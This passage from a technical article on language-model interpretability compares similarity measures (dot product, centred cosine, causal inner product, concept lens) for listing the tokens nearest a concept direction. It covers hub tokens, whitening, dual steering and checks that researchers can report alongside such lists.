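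The example also shows the limits of the original theory. Park and colleagues' definition, as Xiong restates it, requires that adding a concept direction to a hidden state leave the probabilities of other concepts unchanged. Adding Σ⁻¹w here violates that requirement because it lowers the probability of a parent from 0.85 to 0.73. The problem didn't arise in the earlier example with "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" because every word had a partner of the other gender, but many words in real vocabularies, such as "friend", have no such partner.

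### Testing dual steering

Park, Nief and colleagues tested dual steering on Gemma-3-4B with concepts such as English to French and a verb to its third-person form. They used more than 300 word pairs and took hidden states from 10,000 passages of web text. They compared dual steering with adding the probe directly. They stopped steering when the target words had 99.99% of the total probability of the words in the pairs.

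Both methods made the target words more likely, but dual steering changed the remaining probabilities less. It did better on all three measures that they plotted:

- how much total probability stayed on the word pairs,
- how far the probabilities of other distinctions moved, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence,
- how much the ranking of those other distinctions changed.

In one example, a text about the cost to US taxpayers ended with "to build and", and the probe was meant to change verbs to their third-person form. Adding the probe directly temporarily made the unrelated token "to" much more likely. Dual steering moved probability from "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates". A similar difference appeared in MetaCLIP-2, which matches text with images. During steering from cats to dogs, the direct method temporarily ranked an image containing both animals first.

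The advantage depended on the kind of direction. Directly adding a difference of average hidden states kept the total probability of the word pairs fairly stable for several concepts, although the ranking of other distinctions could still change. This fits the theory, because such a difference is context-side and needs no conversion before it is added to a hidden state. The comparison did not include Σ⁻¹w, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from adapting to the context and how much would have come from a fixed whitening matrix.

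The theory also assumes a perfect probe, meaning that all hidden states with the same probe score give the concept the same probability. But in the measurements, hidden states produced by dual steering usually gave the concept a lower probability than natural ones with the same score.

In principle, the same geometry could give a separate neighbour list for each context, with wᵀCov(u | h)⁻¹u_y as the score. The calculation becomes unstable when the model is confident. If "father" and "uncle" have nearly all the probability, Cov(u | h) contains almost no variation between male and female words, and its inverse depends mostly on tiny variances. Park, Nief and colleagues handle this in steering by adding a ridge of 0.005. Any part of w outside the directions in which the likely tokens vary is then multiplied by 1/0.005, or 200. When a very confident prediction leaves so little variation, its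 list could therefore be close to the ordinary dot-product list.

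## How much do real neighbour lists change, and which measure fits which question?

Changing the similarity measure can replace most of a neighbour list, but it is still unclear how much the choice matters for concept directions. No published study appears to rank the whole vocabulary against a set of concept directions by dot product, centred cosine and causal inner product, then test which list describes each concept best. Existing comparisons use other queries, such as single tokens or whole hidden states, or judge the measures by something other than a token list.

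### Spelling variants before meanings

He et al. came closest to a direct test. In Qwen3.5-2B, they subtracted the unembedding vector of "insect" from that of "bug" and ranked the vocabulary by cosine with the difference. Variants of the two words ranked first. Words for the software sense, such as "debug", "glitch" and "flaw", ranked lower, with about half the cosine of the leading tokens. For "bug" minus "error", the top 30 tokens were all word pieces, translations or differently capitalised versions of the two words.

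Two versions of the cosine ranking behaved the same way, but the comparison didn't include the dot product or the causal inner product. By the reversal condition, "glitch" would overtake the leading variant on the dot product only if its vector were about twice as long as the variant's, so switching to the dot product probably wouldn't have brought the software words to the top. Averaging the differences of several word pairs might help more, because the pairs would share a meaning but not a spelling. A longer list would also help, because the first few tokens show which words were used to build the direction but not what separates them.

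### Tokens that appear in many lists

A hub is a token that appears in the neighbour lists of many different queries. In *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025) looked for hubs in five models with roughly seven to eight billion parameters each. They kept the ten nearest neighbours of every query and counted a token as a hub if it appeared in at least 100 lists.

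Their first queries were final hidden states from 50,000 20-word excerpts in each of three text collections. They ranked tokens by predicted probability, which gives the same order as the dot product. On a sample of the Pile, its training data, Pythia had 540 hubs, which appeared in an average of 598 lists each. About 1% of the vocabulary therefore filled 65% of the 500,000 places in the lists. The biggest hubs were the line break, "and", "the", the comma and "in".

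These hubs tend to appear in more neighbour lists the more frequent they are in the text at hand. Among Pythia's hubs, the number of appearances had a rank correlation of 0.71 with token frequency in that text, but only 0.25 with frequency in a collection of books. When Pythia's top prediction was a hub, it was right 39% of the time, compared with 28% for other tokens.

Common tokens are therefore a reasonable result when searching with a whole hidden state. Searching with the difference between two average hidden states should return fewer of them, because the subtraction cancels the preference for common tokens that both averages share.

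Nielsen and colleagues then used each token's unembedding vector as the query and changed only the measure. They tested Euclidean distance, Euclidean distance between vectors scaled to length 1, and the softmax of the dot product. Euclidean distance between scaled vectors ranks tokens in the same order as cosine, and the softmax ranks them in the same order as the dot product. The share of all top-ten places that hubs filled is the number of hubs times their average number of appearances, divided by the total number of places.

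| Model | Euclidean distance | Cosine | Dot product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | 67% | 8% | 10% |
| OLMo-7B | 57% | under 0.1% | 0.7% |
| OPT-6.7B | 70% | 17% | 19% |
| Mistral-7B | 48% | 23% | 21% |
| Llama-3-8B | 63% | 23% | 22% |

Pythia's 219 Euclidean hubs filled 67% of the places in the Euclidean lists but can't have filled more than about 8% in the cosine lists, so on average at least about six of a token's ten neighbours must differ between the two measures. In OPT, a single token appeared in 49,567 of about 50,000 Euclidean lists.

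Hubs had similar shares under cosine and the dot product, but the biggest hubs were mostly different. In Llama-3, the top cosine hubs included "artisanlib" and a Ukrainian word ending, while the top dot-product hubs were code fragments such as "HeaderCode" and "addCriterion". Switching from the dot product to cosine may therefore replace some meaningless neighbours with other meaningless ones. OLMo had almost no hubs under cosine, so the problem also depends on the model.

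Among vocabulary hubs, the number of lists a token appeared in had little consistent correlation with its frequency. Hubs as a group could still be much rarer than other tokens, since most of Pythia's Euclidean hubs never occurred in the sample of the Pile.

The standard explanation for such hubs is that distances become nearly equal in high dimensions, so a token slightly closer to the centre than the others becomes a near neighbour of almost everything. Nielsen and colleagues found that pattern of distances between token vectors in Pythia and OPT, but not in OLMo, Mistral or Llama-3, although those three also had meaningless hubs. Even in Pythia, the number of dimensions isn't the whole explanation, because it stayed fixed during training while the number of hubs grew. Under cosine, Pythia's vocabulary had no hubs after 16,000 training steps, 8 after 64,000 and 213 at the end.

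### "Queen" before and after whitening

In *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025) tested whitening on the unembedding vectors of Gemma-2-2B. Two of these researchers also helped propose the causal inner product. The team trained a sparse autoencoder with 2,048 broad features, each with 32 narrower ones beneath it, on whitened vectors and on raw ones. For each broad feature that was active on a chosen word, they listed the words that activated it most strongly. The table shows examples from these lists for "Queen", in order of activation.

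| Whitened vectors | Raw vectors |
|---|---|
| "King", "king", "kings" | "ného", single letters |
| "lady", "woman" | "2", "9", "3", brackets |
| "Qu", "qu" | "Ersten", "meg", "vs" |
| "Officer", "Engineer", "Professor" | "honda", "času", "esting" |
| "chairman", "CEO" | "npy", Japanese words, punctuation |

The whitened features separate royalty, women, spelling and job titles, while the raw features have no obvious theme. For "Chicago", the strongest whitened feature lists cities such as Toronto and Atlanta, while the strongest raw feature lists "nosti", "additem" and "dbus". Muchane and colleagues conclude that whitening is necessary for learning meaningful features from these vectors.

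This is weaker evidence about neighbour lists because the examples show autoencoder features that respond to "Queen", not the tokens nearest to it. Muchane and colleagues chose the examples by hand and reported no scores. They also didn't tune the training settings, which may suit whitened vectors better than raw ones. The raw run's five features for "Queen" had activations between 0.14 and 0.15, whereas the strongest whitened feature reached 0.53, so the raw autoencoder may have trained badly. Raw cosine did find related word forms in Qwen3.5-2B, which suggests that raw token vectors can contain useful information. Searching for the tokens nearest to "Queen" with and without whitening would show how much of the difference comes from the measure.

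### The concept lens

A hidden state contains much more than a word's meaning. For "boat", it can also record that the word is a singular noun, begins with "b" and looks like "coat". In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) tried to isolate the meaning before looking for neighbours in Llama-2-7B.

They used attention heads that copy information from earlier in the text. Token induction heads copy exact tokens, while concept induction heads copy the meanings of words. Each head has a value matrix V, which reads from a hidden state, and an output matrix O, which writes the result back. If x is a hidden state, OVx is what the head would copy from it. The concept lens adds up these products for the 80 heads that copy meanings most strongly:

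L = Σ OV.

To test the lens, Feucht and colleagues used word analogies:

1. Place each word after a fixed phrase, as in "She travelled to Athens", and take the hidden state of its last token at a chosen layer.
2. Multiply every hidden state by L.
3. Calculate Athens − Greece + China.
4. Check whether Beijing is the nearest of all the words in the task.

The concept lens reached 80% accuracy, compared with 47% for raw hidden states. A token lens, built the same way from token induction heads, was better at spelling changes such as "coding" − "code" + "dance" = "dancing". Feucht and colleagues report that the token lens reached around 80% accuracy on such tasks, compared with around 30% for raw hidden states.

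Summing the matrices of all the model's attention heads worked less well than the better of the two lenses on 11 of the 14 main tasks. The choice of heads therefore matters, and multiplying by arbitrary weights from the model would not have been enough. Reducing the lenses from 4,096 dimensions to 256 did not lower accuracy, so most of the dimensions were unnecessary for these comparisons.

The concept lens and the token lens each define another inner product. The dot product of Lx and Ly is xᵀLᵀLy, so LᵀL takes the place of the matrix M. Σ⁻¹ adjusts every axis according to how much the vocabulary varies along it, while LᵀL keeps the information that selected attention heads copy. The best measure depends on what the researcher wants to know. For "boat", the concept lens should rank words like "ship" higher, while the token lens should do so for words that look similar.

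The candidates in this test were only the words in each task, so the test doesn't show that a search through the whole vocabulary would be equally accurate. Some relations, such as opposites, can't work as analogies, because "possible" − "impossible" would have to equal "impossible" − "possible". Even on easier tasks such as present participles, wrong answers were often words from the original sum.

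To apply the concept lens to a direction v from a middle layer, a researcher could run many candidate words through the model, collect their hidden states at that layer, multiply v and each hidden state by L, and then compare v with each state. This would keep both vectors on the context side, but nobody seems to have tested it on concept directions.

### When cosine loses to other measures

Evidence from text embeddings suggests that cosine might do badly when a few directions hold much of the variance. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, compared 19 similarity measures on 19 models that turn sentences into vectors. In the ten models with evenly spread variance, the best alternative improved the rank correlation with human labels by 0.001 over cosine. In the nine with concentrated variance, the average improvement was 0.055.

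A measure that compares the rank order of the two vectors' coordinates gained 0.053 in those nine models. After Parupudi removed the dominant directions, cosine recovered most of its loss. For a token search, this result supports checking whether one coordinate holds an unusually large share of the variance (Parupudi's threshold was 1%). The rank-based measure is harder to recommend, because rotating a model's vectors changes the measure's scores but not the cosines.

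A better score on one task also doesn't guarantee more interpretable results. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) replaced the dot product with cosine in the encoder of a sparse autoencoder for Qwen3-8B. The accuracy of classifiers that used only the best feature rose from 0.667 to about 0.81, while reconstruction quality stayed the same. The paper also had a language model describe each feature and predict from the description where the feature would be active. Those scores hardly changed, with 20.1% for the dot product and 19.2% and 21.3% for two versions of cosine.

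### Matching the measure to the question

| Question | Measure | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| What does adding a context-side v do to the output? | Dot product with the unembedding vectors, with the final normalisation's gain folded in | Ignores the layers after v, and a higher logit doesn't guarantee a higher probability |
| Which tokens point most specifically towards a direction? | Cosine with centred token vectors | Depends on the coordinates and ignores the size of the effect |
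| Which tokens express a token-side concept w? | Causal inner product, with the regulariser stated | Sensitive to errors along low-variance axes |
| What does a context-side v resemble at the input? | Cosine with centred input embeddings | Doesn't show which tokens v promotes |

The first measure is the standard one on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing autoencoder features. According to *SCOPE* (2025), the site multiplies a feature's direction by the unembedding matrix and lists the tokens with the highest and lowest scores. The lowest-scoring tokens are the ones whose logits the feature lowers most.

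A token's probability can fall even if its logit rises. Adding v to the final hidden state h changes the token's log-probability by

v·u_y − log Σ_z P(z | h) exp(v·u_z).

The second term is the same for every token and is at least as large as the average logit change, weighted by the tokens' original probabilities. If v raises a token's logit by 1 but raises the logits of the most likely tokens by 2, the token will usually become less likely. A dot-product list therefore shows which tokens gain most relative to the others, but which of them become more likely depends on the context.

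The square of the centred cosine is the share of a token vector's squared length that lies along the direction v. A cosine of 0.3 corresponds to 9%, so even a strong match usually leaves most of the token's vector unexplained. Centred cosine is useful for finding tokens whose vectors contain little besides v, but adding v may affect those tokens only weakly.

For a token-side w, the causal score with a regulariser is

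wᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹(u_y − μ).

The effect of λ depends on the scale of the token vectors, so λ is clearer when stated as a multiple of the average variance per axis. Setting λ to 0.01 times that average limits any axis to 101 times the weight of an axis with average variance, and setting it to 0.1 times the average lowers the limit to 11 times. Searching with both values shows whether the list depends on the smallest variances. If the top tokens change completely, neither list is strong evidence for what w represents.

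Input embeddings can help identify the words that activate a feature. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) calculated the cosine between each feature's decoder vector and the input embedding of the token that activated it most. The mean was 0.674 for features that respond to a single token and 0.392 for features with several meanings. A cosine of around 0.4 with one token is far above what random directions would give in a space with thousands of dimensions, but it doesn't show that the feature represents only that token.

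The cosines also fell in later layers, so an input-embedding list is less useful there. For 89% of the single-token features, the token that activated the feature was also the one whose logit it raised most. The input and output lists can therefore have the same top token for simple features, but finding out what a feature promotes still requires an output search.

The causal inner product doesn't fit the input search, because v and an input embedding are both context-side vectors. For two context-side vectors v₁ and v₂ from the last layer, the corresponding formula is v₁ᵀΣv₂, which uses Σ instead of its inverse. This product is the covariance of their logit changes over the vocabulary, so it is high when both vectors promote the same tokens. That interpretation is unreliable for an input embedding, which still has to pass through every layer.

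### How different are two lists?

The simplest check is to run the same search with two measures and compare the top k tokens. If two lists of length k share m tokens, their Jaccard overlap is the number of shared tokens divided by the number of different tokens in the combined list:

m / (2k − m).

Two top-ten lists that share four tokens contain 16 different tokens between them, so their overlap is 4/16, or 0.25. If they share eight, the overlap is 8/12, or 0.67. The overlap ignores order, so the researcher should also say whether the first token changed.

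It helps to merge "King", "king" and "KING" before cutting each list to ten entries. Otherwise, two lists with the same themes can overlap little because they contain different spellings. The unmerged lists are still worth keeping, because the spellings may be part of what the direction represents.

A low overlap may come from an imprecise direction instead of a real disagreement between the measures. You can estimate the effect of imprecision by splitting the word pairs or texts into random halves many times, each time building a direction from each half and comparing the two lists under a single measure. If lists from different halves overlap no more than lists from different measures, the choice of examples matters at least as much as the choice of measure. Each half has fewer examples than the full set, so this test somewhat exaggerates the imprecision.

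### Would a random direction give the same tokens?

A token may be near the top of a list because it is a hub. You can check this by searching with 1,000 random directions and counting how often each token reaches the top ten. In a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the average token should appear 0.2 times. If a token in the real list also appears in 200 of the random lists, its place in the real list is very weak evidence that it is related to the concept.

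The random directions should be built in the same way as the real one. If the real direction is an average of 12 word-pair differences, each random direction can be the average of 12 differences between randomly chosen tokens. If it is a difference between the average hidden states of two groups of texts, each random direction can be the same difference for two random groups of the same sizes. Directions drawn uniformly from the whole space are easier to make, but they could miss hubs that appear only along the directions in which real vectors vary.

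Dividing each token's score by its standard deviation over the random directions is another possible correction, but it can turn one measure into another. With directions drawn evenly from the whole space, the standard deviation of a token's centred dot product is proportional to the length of its centred vector, so dividing by it gives the same ranking as centred cosine. If the random directions have covariance Σ, dividing the causal score by its standard deviation gives the same ranking as the causal cosine. A correction that appears to remove hubs may therefore partly just change what the score measures.

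### Does the list only reflect frequency?

You can compare each listed token's score with the scores of 100 other tokens of the same kind (complete words or word pieces) that have similar counts in the training text, or in a similar collection if the training text isn't available. If the listed token scores higher than 99 of them, its frequency alone is unlikely to explain its score. If it ranks near the middle, the search has mostly found tokens of a certain frequency.

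The same idea works for directions. Suppose the French words in a set of English–French pairs are typically ten times rarer than the English words. A researcher could build a comparison direction from pairs of English words in which the second word is also ten times rarer. Tokens that rank high for both directions probably do so because they are rare, while French words that rank high only for the English–French direction are better evidence that it represents language.

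Glitch tokens, padding tokens and unused vocabulary entries need a separate check. Before training their autoencoder on Gemma-2-2B's vocabulary, Muchane and colleagues discarded rare and meaningless tokens, reducing it from 256,128 tokens to 186,032. The discarded tokens made up more than a quarter of the vocabulary, enough to substantially affect μ and Σ.

Removing tokens doesn't change the order of the remaining ones under the dot product, but it can under centred cosine or the causal inner product if the researcher recalculates μ and Σ. Researchers should therefore run the search on both the full and the reduced vocabulary. A frequency threshold based only on English text would be a poor filter for a multilingual model, because it would remove ordinary words from other languages.

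### Do the listed tokens gain probability?

A steering test checks whether the model becomes more likely to produce the listed tokens:

1. Choose at least 100 ordinary prompts that played no part in making the direction.
2. Record the probabilities of the listed tokens and of frequency-matched comparison tokens.
3. Add v at the layer it came from, at several strengths.
4. Record the probabilities again, and compare the average changes in log-probability for the two groups.
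5. Repeat the test with random directions of the same length.

A comparison of two measures should use only the tokens that appear in just one of their neighbour lists. It should report the final probabilities as well as the changes.

At the last layer, this test favours the dot product by construction if the scale of the final normalisation stays fixed, because the tokens with the highest v·u_y then gain the most log-probability, whatever v represents. The test is more informative when v comes from an earlier layer, because the remaining layers can change v's effect.

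A token-side direction has a similar problem, because adding Σ⁻¹w favours the causal list and adding w favours the dot-product list. Pairs of natural contexts are a fairer test because they don't require adding either vector. For a gender direction, the researcher could compare the model's predictions after "He is the monarch of England, " and "She is the monarch of England, ", and see which list contains more of the tokens that became more likely. The test should use many sentence pairs, since a single pair may also differ in other ways.

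### What to report with a list of neighbours

Two researchers can use the same named measure and still get different lists, for example if they handle the model's final normalisation differently. Hollowell found that the stored weights of this normalisation in Gemma-2-27B range from about −1.10 to 81.50. The model adds 1 to each weight before multiplying, so the gains range from about −0.10 to 82.50. Leaving out the gains would treat all coordinates equally, although the model scales them very differently. Using the stored weights as the gains would make the contribution of the coordinate at −1.10 about 11 times too large.

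A published list should therefore state:

- the exact model, the layer, and whether the direction is context-side or token-side,
- how the researcher made the direction, including the number of word pairs or texts,
- which token matrix the search used, and how it handled the final normalisation and any later layers,
- the formula for the measure, including whether the token vectors or the query were centred,
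- for the causal inner product, which tokens went into Σ and the size of the regulariser,
- which tokens the researcher removed from the vocabulary, and whether the list merges spelling variants,
- the number of tokens kept and their scores, not just a selection of the most interpretable ones,
- the overlap with at least one other measure, and the results of the random-direction, frequency and steering checks.
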